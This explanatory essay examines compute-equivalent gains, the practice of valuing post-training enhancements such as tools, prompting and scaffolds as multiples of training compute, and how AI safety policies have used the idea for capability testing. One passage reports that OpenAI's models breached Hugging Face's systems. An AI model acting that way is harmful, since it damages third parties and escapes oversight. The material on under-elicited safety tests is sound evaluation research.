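# Limits of measuring AI capability gains as multiples of training compute

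## What does it mean to say that an enhancement is worth ten times the training compute?

AI developers can make a finished model more capable without training a new one. They can connect it to a calculator or a web browser, reword its instructions, let it attempt a problem a hundred times and keep the best attempt, or train it a little further on well-chosen examples. Researchers call these techniques post-training enhancements. They are hard to compare because one may raise a mathematics score while another improves answers about history. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain et al., 2023) proposes measuring them all in terms of training compute, which developers already count. An enhancement's compute-equivalent gain (CEG) is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to produce the same improvement on a given test.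 An enhancement "worth ten times the training compute" has a CEG of ten on some test.

### Training compute and scaling curves

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). For a language model, it is roughly six times the number of parameters (the internal values that training adjusts) times the number of tokens (fragments of words) processed during training. The language model OPT-66B has 66 billion parameters and processed about 280 billion tokens, so its training took about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, took about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP. Only outside estimates exist for GPT-4, commonly near 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Davidson and colleagues cite a figure of about $50 million for its training compute alone.

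Models trained with more compute generally do better, and a task's scaling curve describes how performance on that task changes with training compute. On one mathematics test, OpenAI researchers compared two systems whose underlying models differed about 200-fold in training compute. The smaller solved 52% of the problems and the larger solved 72%. With enough such points, researchers can use the curve to predict a score from an amount of compute, or to estimate how much compute would normally produce a given score. The compute-equivalent gain relies on the second use.

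### Five kinds of enhancement

Davidson and colleagues sorted post-training enhancements into five kinds, which overlap at the edges. An experiment from their survey illustrates each.

- Tools. OpenAI researchers recorded people answering questions with a web browser and fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 6,200 of these demonstrations, that is, trained it a little further on them. They called the result WebGPT. An eightfold increase in the number of demonstrations improved its answers more than a move from a 13-billion-parameter model to a 175-billion-parameter one.
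- Prompting. In chain-of-thought prompting, the user shows the model a few problems with the reasoning written out, and the model then writes out its own reasoning before it answers. On grade-school mathematics this helped PaLM, a Google model with 62 billion parameters, more than growth to 540 billion parameters did.
- Scaffolding. A scaffold is software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a loop of actions, turning it into an agent. With a scaffold called LATS, a model writes code, tests it, reflects on the failures and searches through the alternatives. GPT-3.5 inside LATS outscored GPT-4 with ordinary prompting on HumanEval, a programming test.
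- Solution choice. A model proposes 100 answers to a mathematical word problem, and a second copy, fine-tuned to judge whether answers are correct, picks the most promising. A 6-billion-parameter model with this "verifier" beat a 175-billion-parameter model without it.
- Data. A model writes coding puzzles and solutions to them, an interpreter throws out the solutions that fail, and researchers fine-tune the model on the rest. The smallest model in the experiment gained more from this than from a switch to the largest, which had taken 22 times the compute.

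An evaluator who tests a model without these enhancements will underestimate it. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a model shows in a test and what it could do with better prompting, tools or fine-tuning. It affects safety testing as well as research. Anthropic (2026), which develops the Claude models, still lists on its policy page the lapses it found in October 2024 after a year of testing its models for dangerous capabilities. Some of the tests had lacked chain-of-thought prompting, or the equally basic practice of sampling several answers and counting the best. Anthropic judged that the risk of having missed much was low. The PaLM result suggests that such a miss can be large, since an evaluator who left out chain of thought on grade-school mathematics would have overlooked a bigger improvement than the one from a ninefold larger model.

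### The definition, and the case of Toolformer

In each of these comparisons an enhancement did more for a model than a large increase in scale. Davidson and colleagues turned comparisons of this sort into a number in four steps:

1. Take a model trained with compute C and measure its performance, p, without the enhancement.
2. Measure the performance, p*, of a model trained with the same compute C and then given the enhancement.
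3. Estimate C′, the training compute that a model without the enhancement would need to reach p*.
4. Divide. The CEG is C′/C.

The definition assumes that all the models are compute-optimal, meaning that none of them could have reached the same performance with less training compute. Otherwise a developer could make an enhancement look good by comparing it with a wasteful training run.

Step 3 is difficult because it concerns a model that usually does not exist. The authors used published results instead of running their own experiments, so in most cases they found only a lower bound on C′. If an enhanced small model beats a larger model without the enhancement, C′ must exceed the larger model's compute.

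Toolformer, for example, started from GPT-J, an open model with about 6 billion parameters that took about 1.5 × 10²² FLOP to train. It fine-tuned GPT-J to call five tools: a calculator, a question-answering system, a search engine, a translation system and a calendar. The fine-tuning ran for 2,000 steps on about 260 million tokens and used about 10¹⁹ FLOP, roughly 0.1% of the original training compute.

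On tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and questions about dates, Toolformer beat GPT-3. GPT-3 was trained with 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, so C′ must be larger than that, and the CEG is above 3.1 × 10²³ divided by 1.5 × 10²², or about 20. On a set of question-answering tests, the comparison model was OPT-66B, trained with 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP, which gives a CEG above 7. On translation, Toolformer showed no significant improvement even though it could use a translation tool, so the CEG is 1, meaning no gain.

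The CEG for the same fine-tuned model with the same five tools therefore ranges from 1 to more than 20 depending on the test, so "Toolformer is worth twenty times the compute" is incomplete without the name of the test. The bound of 20 also depends on treating GPT-3 as a bigger GPT-J, although different organisations trained the two models on different data. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that the relation between compute and capability varies between model families, so a CEG is always relative to a family. The figure is good evidence that the tools helped a great deal on those tests, but much weaker evidence that the right number is 20 and not 10 or 40.

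### Why evaluators wanted a common unit

Percentages alone are not enough to judge whether a 10% gain on a competition mathematics test is more impressive than a 10% gain on a multiple-choice test of knowledge, or how either compares with a 10% fall in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word. Training compute was an attractive common yardstick for such gains because research on scaling had found a strong relationship between compute and general capability. There was also a precedent in the work of Hilton and colleagues, who earlier in 2023 had defined a model's "intrinsic performance" as the least training compute needed to reach the same result.

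The second motive was governance. Few organisations can afford a training run on the scale of GPT-4's, but many can afford to fine-tune a model or write a scaffold for one. Anyone who wanted to control AI by monitoring large training runs needed to know how much progress could happen outside them. If that progress was expressed as a multiple of training compute, they could combine it directly with the compute used in the runs.

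Davidson and colleagues gave these estimates for the five examples above. Inference compute is the computation used to run a model rather than to train it.

| Enhancement | CEG on the test in question | Fine-tuning cost, as a share of training compute | Inference compute, as a multiple of the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (tools) | over 13 | about 0.01% | 1 |
| Chain of thought (prompting) | over 9 | none | up to 10 |
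| LATS (scaffolding) | over 10 | none | about 80 |
| Verifier (solution choice) | over 26 | about 0.05% | 200 |
| Self-written puzzles (data) | over 22 | about 0.04% | 1 |

The LATS row is a literal case of an enhancement worth ten times the training compute, but the figure is uncertain. OpenAI had not disclosed the training compute of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, so the factor of ten between them comes from two outside estimates.

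Most of the enhancements surveyed improved performance by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some by more than a twentyfold increase. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, a summary by Epoch AI, a research institute that collaborated on the study, puts the typical gain at 5 to 30 times the training compute on relevant tests. Fine-tuning typically had a one-time cost of less than 1% of the original training cost. Running costs did not change for many of the techniques but rose roughly a hundredfold for others.

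These results are now dated, since they come from GPT-3, PaLM and the first systems built on GPT-4. The researchers had little confidence in any single estimate, but thought the set as a whole was informative about the typical benefit. Even in 2023, they found smaller gains when they repeated the chain-of-thought calculation with data from more recent models.

### Three claims inside the word "fungible"

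Measuring things in a common unit encourages people to treat them as interchangeable, and so to assume that an enhancement worth N times the training compute can substitute for N times the compute. This assumption combines three claims.

- The gain holds on the task measured. On this test, the enhanced model does as well as a model with N times the training compute.
- The gain holds on other tasks. The enhanced model would also match the larger one on tests that nobody has run.
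- The gain brings the model as close to danger as the extra compute would. If N times the compute would take a model most of the way to being able to help build a weapon, so will the enhancement.

An enhancement's compute-equivalent gain (CEG) describes its effect only on the task measured. Davidson and colleagues note that a CEG of 5 on one benchmark need not make an enhancement as useful overall as five times the training compute, since enhancements are often specific to a domain, while the benefits of extra training tend to be general. Toolformer, for example, did not translate better than GPT-J, although a model trained with twenty times GPT-J's compute would be expected to.

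Whether an enhancement brings a model closer to a danger threshold is a separate question from whether its gains transfer to tasks in general. A danger threshold is the level of a specific capability at which a developer or regulator judges that serious harm becomes possible without further safeguards. Companies usually define it by the help a model could give people, such as someone with a basic scientific education who wants to make a biological weapon. An enhancement could greatly improve a dangerous capability and do nothing for most other tasks. Davidson and colleagues give the example of a GPT-4 agent that other researchers had connected to laboratory robots for synthesising chemicals. Conversely, a calculator might be worth twenty times the training compute on arithmetic without bringing anyone closer to making a pathogen.

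A claim about the measured task is enough for an academic comparison of prompting methods, but a safety policy that uses multiples of compute to decide when to test for dangerous capabilities must be based on a claim about those capabilities.

### How company safety policies used the unit

A company that plans to test its models for dangerous capabilities has to decide how often to test them. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of a written policy on such matters in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later counted twelve developers that had published one. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, an early example, took effect in September 2023. Anthropic says it encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar frameworks within months.

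In that first policy, Anthropic (2023) set its testing interval in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms and data. The adjustment lets an evaluator compare models trained by different methods. In an example from a footnote to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a developer triples its training compute and also finds algorithms that make each operation three times as productive, so its effective compute grows ninefold. Anthropic proposed to track effective compute by following how a measure of capability, such as the error in predicting a test set of text, improves with scale. This method reads a scaling curve backward, as the CEG does, but for a whole model rather than a single enhancement.

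Anthropic's rule in 2023 was to test models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, in the middle of a training run if necessary, and also every three months "to monitor fine-tuning/tooling/etc improvements". Anthropic added a sixfold safety buffer, so if a model would become dangerous at effective compute T, the tests were meant to give a warning at about T/6. In the worst case, a model passes a test just below T/6 and training continues until the next test, at four times the effective compute, or about two thirds of T. That is still below the dangerous level by a factor of 1.5.

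That margin is small compared with the survey's figures. If enhancements were interchangeable with compute as far as danger is concerned, one worth a factor of five, discovered between two tests, would have been more than three times the margin. Anthropic partly addressed this by counting a model as dangerous if it could cross the line with post-training techniques that cost less than 1% as much as its training, and by undertaking to test with something close to the best techniques it knew. Only techniques invented or improved after a test could then cause a surprise, and the three-month testing schedule was meant to catch those.

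OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, of December 2023, is usually credited with the tightest interval between evaluations, a doubling of effective compute. The first version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, of May 2024, aimed to evaluate models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Anthropic and Google DeepMind each set a separate time interval to account for enhancements. If either company had trusted a conversion from enhancements into compute, an interval based on compute alone would have been enough.

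Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) called for a full assessment when a model's results on relevant automated tests showed a fourfold gain in effective compute, or when six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had accumulated. It measured the accumulated methods in calendar months "since we do not yet have a metric to estimate the impact" of such methods more precisely. It said research on a combined metric was ongoing, and linked on the same page to the paper by Davidson and colleagues. Elsewhere, though, the policy did put a number on enhancements. To define a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, it estimated the normal pace by multiplying three annual factors: 4.2 for growth in training compute, 2.8 for better algorithms and 3 for post-training enhancements, which makes about 35. Multiplying them assumes that a gain from one source can substitute for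 an equal gain from another. Anthropic called the 3 an informal estimate and did not use it to decide when to test a model.

The same revision removed the sixfold buffer. Anthropic reported that its tests in one domain had never been designed to establish the buffer, and that its techniques could not predict one with confidence. The revision also lengthened the interval between tests, because the three-month interval had pushed teams to test often rather than thoroughly, and the company had missed its latest deadline by three days while improving its elicitation.

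The fourfold rule and the six-month rule stayed in force in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) until Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Under version 3.4, effective July 2026, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. Between reports, it publishes an extra analysis when it releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than those whose risks it has already analysed, or within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. These timing rules don't use a multiple of compute. The old unit remains only in the footnote with the ninefold example, which helps define what a doubling of the rate of AI progress would look like.

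Google DeepMind has moved in the same direction. Under version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company assesses a new frontier model before its first external deployment. It assesses a later version if that version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, and if the change could undermine the earlier case that the risks were acceptable. Staff check for such changes after each post-training run, using the model's size and general benchmark scores, among other things. The company still describes a safety buffer, with "alert thresholds" that a model should trigger before it can reach a dangerous level between assessments, but it bases them on test results and expert judgement rather than a factor of six. It also tries to test models with suitable scaffolds and inference compute, so the assessment includes these enhancements directly and fewer need to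 be converted into equivalent training compute.

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is organised around three tracked areas of capability. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to severe risks. In August, after the company's models had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reported that a new version was coming. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) added that OpenAI had paused some of its training for two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the company's added urgency about safeguards to the breach and to preliminary evidence that a coming model, Astra, might meet the framework's Critical threshold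 for cyberattack capability.

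## Why can the same enhancement be worth six times the compute on one test and a million on another?

Anthropic's old policy counted enhancements in calendar months because the company had no metric for converting them into compute. The conversion is difficult partly because of the arithmetic. A compute-equivalent gain compares the points that an enhancement adds to a score with the points that extra training compute usually adds. The result of that comparison is used as an exponent, so modest differences in it produce enormous differences in the compute multiple.

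### From points to compute

On many tests, each tenfold increase in training compute adds roughly the same number of points, at least over some range. A straight line then describes the score:

score = a + b × log₁₀(C)

C is the training compute, a is a constant, and b is the slope, the number of points that a tenfold increase adds. Suppose an enhancement adds d points. A model without it needs some larger compute C′ to gain the same d points, so b × log₁₀(C′/C) = d. Rearranging gives

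CEG = C′/C = 10^(d/b)

The ratio d/b is the number of tenfold increases in compute that the enhancement replaces.

Davidson and colleagues applied this reasoning to an improved verifier, a second model that picks the best of many answers. OpenAI researchers had people mark every step of the training solutions instead of checking only the final answer, and the share of problems solved rose by about 8 percentage points. On the same test, a 200-fold increase in training compute had added 20 points, or about 8.7 points per tenfold increase, so the CEG was about 8. This conversion is fairly reliable because a gain of 8 points is well within the 20-point range used to measure the slope.

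The estimate is much less reliable for LATS, a scaffold that searches through alternative attempts, on HotpotQA, a set of questions whose answers depend on several linked facts. GPT-3.5 scored 32 with an earlier scaffold called ReAct and 71 with LATS, a gain of 39 points. With plain prompting, GPT-4 had beaten GPT-3.5 by 15 points, using roughly ten times the training compute. A slope of 15 points per tenfold increase in compute makes the CEG 10^(39/15), or about 400. Doubling the slope to 30 points would take the square root of the CEG, giving 20, while cutting it to 5 points would cube the CEG, giving about 60 million.

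Davidson and colleagues call the figure of 400 very uncertain because it relies on a line drawn through only two models, which is too few to test whether the relationship is linear. The tenfold ratio of compute between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 is uncertain too. If GPT-4 took only five times the compute of GPT-3.5, the CEG falls to about 66, and if it took twenty times, the CEG rises to about 2,400. The CEG depends as much on the points gained as on the slope. Lifland, Becker and Campos, in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, a working document for the organisation SaferAI, kept the slope of 15 but also considered LATS combined with ReAct, which they credited with 49 points instead of 39. This raised the CEG to about 1,850.

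Uncertainty about even a well-known baseline score can change the estimate substantially. On the programming test HumanEval, GPT-3.5 scored 48% with plain prompting and 87% with LATS. Lifland and colleagues found four published scores for GPT-4 on the same test, ranging from 67% to 87%. A straight-line estimate of the CEG of LATS is about 10 using the highest GPT-4 score and about 110 using the lowest.

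### Minerva

The widest spread in the survey comes from Minerva, a version of PaLM that Google researchers fine-tuned on 118 gigabytes of scientific papers. They kept the mathematical symbols and formatting that standard data cleaning often removes. The fine-tuning took about 10% as much compute as the original training. The researchers also used majority voting, in which the model writes many solutions to a problem and submits the most common answer.

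Davidson and colleagues fitted a straight line to PaLM's scores on four tests and read off these gains:

| Test | CEG of fine-tuning | CEG of fine-tuning and majority voting | Tenfold increases replaced by both (d/b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 5 | 6 | 0.8 |
| MMLU-STEM (multiple-choice science and mathematics) | 5 | 12 | 1.1 |
| OCWCourses (university-level problems) | 67 | 2,400 | 3.4 |
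| MATH (competition mathematics) | 1,700 | 1,200,000 | 6.1 |

The combined gain on MATH is about eight times the gain on GSM8K when measured in tenfold increases in compute, but 200,000 times as large when measured as a CEG. Because the slope affects the CEG through an exponent, an error in the slope also distorts large CEGs more than small ones. If the true slope is 20% lower than the estimate, a CEG of 6 becomes about 9, whereas 1,200,000 becomes about 40 million.

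A high ratio of d to b can mean that the enhancement helped a lot, that extra compute helps very little, or some of each, and the CEG alone is not enough to tell which. Davidson and colleagues say that some of the Minerva estimates "seem implausibly high" and suspect that a straight line does not fit how PaLM's scores grew.

Direct comparisons between models give only bounds on the gain. On MATH and OCWCourses, Minerva with 8 billion parameters beat PaLM with 540 billion, so fine-tuning alone was worth more than 67 times the compute. On GSM8K and MMLU-STEM, Minerva with 62 billion parameters fell slightly short of the largest PaLM, so fine-tuning was worth less than 9 times the compute. The gain was therefore much larger on the harder tests under either method. But the largest PaLM took only 67 times the compute of the smallest, so any figure above 67 is an extrapolation beyond the models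 Google had trained.

The likely cause is the assumption that scores rise in a straight line, by the same number of points for every tenfold increase in compute. A percentage score cannot do this forever, and it often follows something closer to an S-curve, rising slowly at the bottom, quickly in the middle and slowly again near the top. Lifland and colleagues fitted such a curve to eleven models' scores on HumanEval. On their curve, a tenfold increase in compute takes a model from 5% to about 14%, but it takes a model at 36% to about 64%. An evaluator who had seen only the climb from 5% to 14% and assumed a straight line would conclude that going from 5% to 64% takes about 2 million times the compute. On the S-curve, it takes about a thousand times. If PaLM was still near the bottom of its S-curve on the hardest mathematics tests, a straight line would have exaggerated Minerva's gains in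 the same way.

A figure as large as 1,200,000 also implies a training run that nobody could carry out. For the smallest PaLM, that run would take more than 2,000 times the estimated training compute of GPT-4. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* notes that the training run implied by a very large CEG may be "a purely fictional hypothetical", because there is not enough text to train on at that scale. Developers could also train on text written by models, but that would probably change the scaling curve on which the estimate depends.

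### Flat curves, falling curves and ceilings

All of these examples at least produce a number. On some tests no finite number is correct, even when researchers have measured the baseline with care. (Dangerous tasks whose curve nobody has measured are a separate problem.)

If more compute does not improve the score, the slope b is zero and the formula divides by zero. Any enhancement that raises the score, whether by one point or fifty, is then worth infinitely many times the compute. If the curve is nearly flat, the CEG is finite but enormous, and it depends mostly on noise in the slope.

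Scores can also fall as models grow, a pattern known as inverse scaling. No larger model of the same kind would then match the enhanced one, so, as Lifland and colleagues point out, the CEG could again be infinite. But when the slope is negative, the formula turns a real gain into a CEG below one, which looks like a loss. This happened when Davidson and colleagues estimated the value of chain-of-thought prompting on Aqua, a mathematical test. A model with 175 billion parameters had done worse on it than one with 52 billion, and the formula gave a CEG of 0.05, equivalent to losing 95% of the compute. Yet the prompting had raised the larger model's score by more than 10 percentage points, and Davidson and colleagues call the estimate meaningless.

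In the remaining case, scores have a ceiling that more compute can't raise. If a tenth of a test's questions concern events that happened after a model's training, a model without a web browser might approach 90% as compute grows but never pass it. With a browser it might score 95%, which no amount of compute would achieve without one.

Researchers sometimes avoid the ceiling by fitting a curve without one. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) compares variants of a model by their loss, a measure of prediction error. Scaling curves for loss often include a floor, an error that remains however long training continues. The paper leaves the floor out of its curve, so every loss above zero corresponds to a finite amount of training. This is sensible when comparing variants whose losses are close to the baseline's. But when a variant's loss is far below any the baseline has reached,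 the finite estimate results from leaving out the floor, and a curve with a floor might have given no estimate.

### WebGPT's "over 220"

WebGPT, the version of GPT-3 with a web browser, had a CEG of over 13 on a set of open-ended questions. On TruthfulQA, Davidson and colleagues estimated a CEG of over 220 when WebGPT also generated several answers and a model trained on human preferences picked the best. They chose this figure because these additions improved a 760-million-parameter model more than increasing its size to 175 billion parameters did, and the larger model took 220 times as much compute to train.

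TruthfulQA is a poor test for measuring enhancements as multiples of training compute. It consists of questions that people often answer with a popular misconception, and when it was introduced in 2021, the largest models tested were generally the least truthful. A bigger model has learned more of what people write, including their mistakes. If growing a model from 760 million to 175 billion parameters doesn't improve its score, any enhancement that adds even a fraction of a point beats that growth and gets a compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of "over 220".

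The bound of 220 on TruthfulQA is just the ratio between the largest and smallest models in the comparison. If OpenAI had also trained a model with ten times the compute and found no improvement, the bound would have risen to 2,200 with no change to WebGPT. The bound of 13 on the open-ended questions is also a ratio of model sizes, but the larger model did better on that test, so the bound is some evidence of how much the browser helped. On TruthfulQA, the change in the score would have been more informative than the CEG.

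Davidson and colleagues also seem to have had doubts. Their summary table gives the figure of 13 but lists only "larger gains" for when WebGPT chooses among several answers. Their method is also meant to exclude safety or alignment tests that are less related to capability, and a test of whether a model repeats falsehoods is arguably one of these.

### Biases in the baseline

Where the curve does rise, its slope can still be wrong in ways that push the CEG in a predictable direction. The PaLM models, for example, were not compute-optimal. Google trained all three sizes on 780 billion tokens, so the largest saw fewer than one and a half tokens for each of its parameters. Later research found that a developer should increase data and parameters together. The largest PaLM therefore gained less from its extra compute than it could have, which makes the slope too shallow and the CEG too high.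 (An overtrained small model would bias the result the other way.)

On PaLM, chain-of-thought prompting had a CEG of about 9 on grade-school mathematics and over 67 on a task that involved joining letters from different words. Davidson and colleagues repeated the estimate using Lanham and colleagues' 2023 results for newer models, which were probably closer to the best balance of data and size. The CEG was between 1.2 and 2 on seven tests. PaLM's undertraining may account for much of the drop, but the tests also changed. Chain of thought helps most with mathematics, and most of the newer tests were less mathematical. The exception was Aqua, for which no estimate was possible. It is therefore unclear how much of the original 9 came from the prompting and how much from PaLM's inefficient training. Lifland and colleagues settled on about 3 as a compromise for an average task.

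A baseline can also make an enhancement look too weak. Epoch AI estimated the value of the extra training and thinking time that distinguish "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before answering. It fitted an S-curve to the scores of OpenAI's GPT models and used it to estimate how much more training compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, the first reasoning model. The estimate was about 9 times on GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions. But later GPT models had better algorithms as well as more compute. A curve that credits all of their progress to compute is too steep, so the estimate for reasoning may be too low.

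Gains still vary between tests in this newer work. For the reasoning models that Epoch AI examined, CEGs ranged from 1 to 100, with a central estimate near 10. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with its largest thinking budget, had a CEG four times as high on a set of competition mathematics problems as on GPQA Diamond. OpenAI's models gained more on one of two mathematics tests, while Anthropic's gained more on the other.

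Published results are also biased because researchers who invent an enhancement choose which tests to report, and they are more likely to compare it with a larger model when the comparison flatters their method. The highest figure in the survey outside Minerva, over 3,900, is for InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions in the way people preferred. That figure comes from a test in which people chose the answers they preferred, so it measured what the training had optimised. InstructGPT showed no gain on many standard language tests. Davidson and colleagues warn about this kind of selection, but they also add to it, because they generally kept the highest CEG when a test allowed several comparisons.

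### Scaling the baseline up or the enhanced model down

The CEG is usually defined by starting from the enhanced model and finding how much bigger an ordinary model must be to match it. An equally reasonable definition would start from the ordinary model and find how much smaller an enhanced model could be and still match it. The two answers agree if the enhancement adds the same number of points at every scale, but otherwise they can differ widely.

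Suppose an enhancement adds 20 points to a model's score. Ordinary models gain 10 points for each tenfold increase in compute, while enhanced models gain 20, because the enhancement works better on larger models. An ordinary model needs 100 times the compute to gain 20 points, so the CEG is 100. But an enhanced model loses 20 points when its compute is cut tenfold, so it needs a tenth of the compute, not a hundredth, to match the original model's score.

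Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* uses both versions in adjacent sentences. It defines the CEG as the additional compute that a model would need without an improved algorithm, then explains a gain of 2 as reaching the same result with half the compute. The difference hardly matters at a factor of two, because the curves can't diverge much over so small a range, but it matters a good deal at factors in the hundreds.

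The clearest measurements of gains that vary with scale concern training algorithms, not post-training enhancements. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) treat the CEG as a function of compute instead of a single number. They trained small language models of two designs, the older LSTM and the Transformer that most current systems use. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extrapolation to the scale of 2017's models gave about 77 times. They conclude that measures of algorithmic efficiency are "strongly reference-dependent".

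*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) calls an advance compute-dependent if it helps little or even hurts at a small scale but helps a lot at a larger one. Some post-training enhancements are compute-dependent. Chain of thought usually helps larger models more, and the smallest versions of Toolformer struggled to learn to use their tools. A CEG measured on a small model may therefore understate the technique's benefit to a large one. Davidson and colleagues measured each enhancement at the scale its inventors used and chose not to extrapolate to other scales.

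### The factor of 1,000 in a governance paper

These caveats are easy to lose when a number from a technical survey is used in a policy argument. In *Position*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), who work at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, argue that AI governance has to cover gains that do not come from improvements to the model itself. One of their concerns is that a government might combine a model with classified data or other restricted assets. To show how large the effect could be, they write that "empirical research" has found specialised datasets to give improvements equivalent to scaling training compute "by a factor of 1000", citing Davidson and colleagues.

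The survey contains no estimate of 1,000 for a specialised dataset. The closest is 1,700 for Minerva's fine-tuning, measured on MATH, which came from a straight line that Davidson and colleagues thought did not fit. The same fine-tuning on the same papers was worth 5 times the compute on GSM8K. In their summary table, Davidson and colleagues reported only "over 67" for the mathematics tests, and they describe their work as non-experimental. The factor of 1,000 is presented without any of these caveats.

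Goemans and colleagues say that the gains from restricted assets are very hard to estimate, and they call for better ways to measure them. Their broader argument would hold with a smaller number, since a gain of 67 times the compute from a specialised dataset would still be large. But the size matters to anyone designing a rule around it. Under Anthropic's former practice of testing after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a 1,000-fold gain corresponds to about five testing intervals, a 67-fold gain to about three, and a fivefold gain to little more than one.

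### Experiments and averages

Davidson and colleagues anticipated most of these objections and gave two replies. The first is that researchers can detect the worst cases by experiment. Testing several unenhanced models of different sizes reveals a flat or falling baseline, and an evaluator can then correct the estimate or leave it out. They recommend controlled experiments on a single family of models, each trained as efficiently as possible, with the tests chosen in advance. It also helps to check whether the enhanced score falls within the range of the baseline scores. The verifier with step-by-step marking passes that check comfortably on the size of its gain, while Minerva on MATH fails it.

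Small-scale experiments show that such measurements are practical. Epoch AI tested algorithmic improvements on a reduced version of GPT-2 with 165 million parameters. Gundlach and colleagues changed one component of a small Transformer at a time and found that most changes were worth less than twice the compute, far below the factors of hundreds or thousands in the survey. But their Transformers had at most 29 million parameters, and an experiment at that size can give a precise slope and still miss a gain that appears only in much larger models.

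The second part of the defence is that the estimates are informative in aggregate, but that depends on how we combine them. The arithmetic mean of Minerva's four combined gains is about 300,000, almost all of it from MATH, while the geometric mean, which averages the exponents, is about 675. Neither describes a typical test. Counting the enhancements that gained more than fivefold is more robust. Most of them did, and the count is the same whether Minerva's gain on MATH was 67 or 1,200,000.

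However, counting the estimates does not remove errors that all push in the same direction. Undertrained baselines and flattering choices of test both inflate the CEG, and the estimate for chain of thought fell from above fivefold to well below it when the models and tests changed. The survey's lower bounds may instead understate the gain, because the biggest model available for comparison may have been too small to show all of it. The estimates are reasonable evidence that techniques that use little compute often improved results on a chosen test as much as a severalfold increase in training compute. They are weaker evidence for the survey's stronger claim that matching such gains would take 10 to 100 times the training compute.

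## What happens when the dangerous task has no scaling curve?

Davidson and colleagues could at least plot PaLM's scores against training compute, even where the scores did not fit a straight line. Safety policies address other tasks, such as breaking into computer networks, helping someone produce a pathogen, or carrying out AI research without supervision. For most of these tasks, an outside evaluator has no comparable set of scores and so cannot estimate a CEG.

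### What a curve requires

To draw a scaling curve, an evaluator needs several models from one family, trained by the same method at different scales, and needs to know how much compute each one took to train. The evaluator also has to run all of them on the same test under the same conditions. The scores have to be well above 0% and well below 100%, because a model that fails every task could be close to succeeding or far from it.

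Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, note that developers usually train an open model at only three to five scales, too few for reliable predictions. Developers also no longer publish training compute for most frontier models, so Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) left it out of their final forecasts in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*.

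A published compute figure may not be enough either. Epoch AI, in an article written with Google DeepMind policy staff, points out that the usual count omits several things that make a model better. These include distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one that took far more compute, and training on text written by other models. For phi-4, a small Microsoft model, generating such text took about a quarter as much compute as the main training run. Reasoning training raises a different problem because it can improve a model greatly with little extra compute. Epoch AI's best guess is that o1 took less than 10% more compute than GPT-4o, yet it scored 77% on GPQA Diamond against GPT-4o's 48%. Plotting score against compute for these two models would give a nearly vertical line.

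Models also often lack scores on a shared test. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) collected published results on four cybersecurity tests and found scores for only two of the models it surveyed, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, and none for the smaller models. *BioTIER* (2026) reports that most frontier companies keep their biology evaluations private and that the public benchmarks are often small or narrow.

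Slopes estimated from small tests are noisy. Cybench, a widely used cybersecurity test, has 40 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden string. Amazon's *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) reports a 7.5% gain on Cybench over an earlier model. If that means percentage points, the gain is three challenges. The developer Reflection used 50 challenges in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), and only ten of them tested long operations.

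Suppose one model solves 16 of 40 challenges and another, with ten times the compute, solves 20. The slope appears to be 10 percentage points per tenfold increase in compute. But if the 40 challenges are a sample of many similar ones, the standard error of the difference is about 11 points, or somewhat less if both models tend to solve the same challenges. The evaluator therefore can't be confident that the slope is above zero, and a slope near zero makes the CEG extremely large.

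Larger tests exist, but they are expensive. CyberGym has 1,507 tasks that ask a model to reproduce known vulnerabilities in real software. *Feyospace-v1* (2026) used a subset of 200 because running all of them at every stage of development was too costly.

Many scores are also near the top or bottom of the scale. GPT-5.6 Sol has reached 93% on CVE-Bench, which leaves little room to measure an improvement. On ExploitGym, which requires turning a software flaw into a working attack, it scored 25% with two hours per task and 35% with six. A much smaller model would probably score close to zero. *CyberCertBench* (2026) compared 11 models on security knowledge tests and found near-perfect scores on the general ones. On a test about a specialised industrial standard, only Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed, with 81%, and a newer Claude model did worse.

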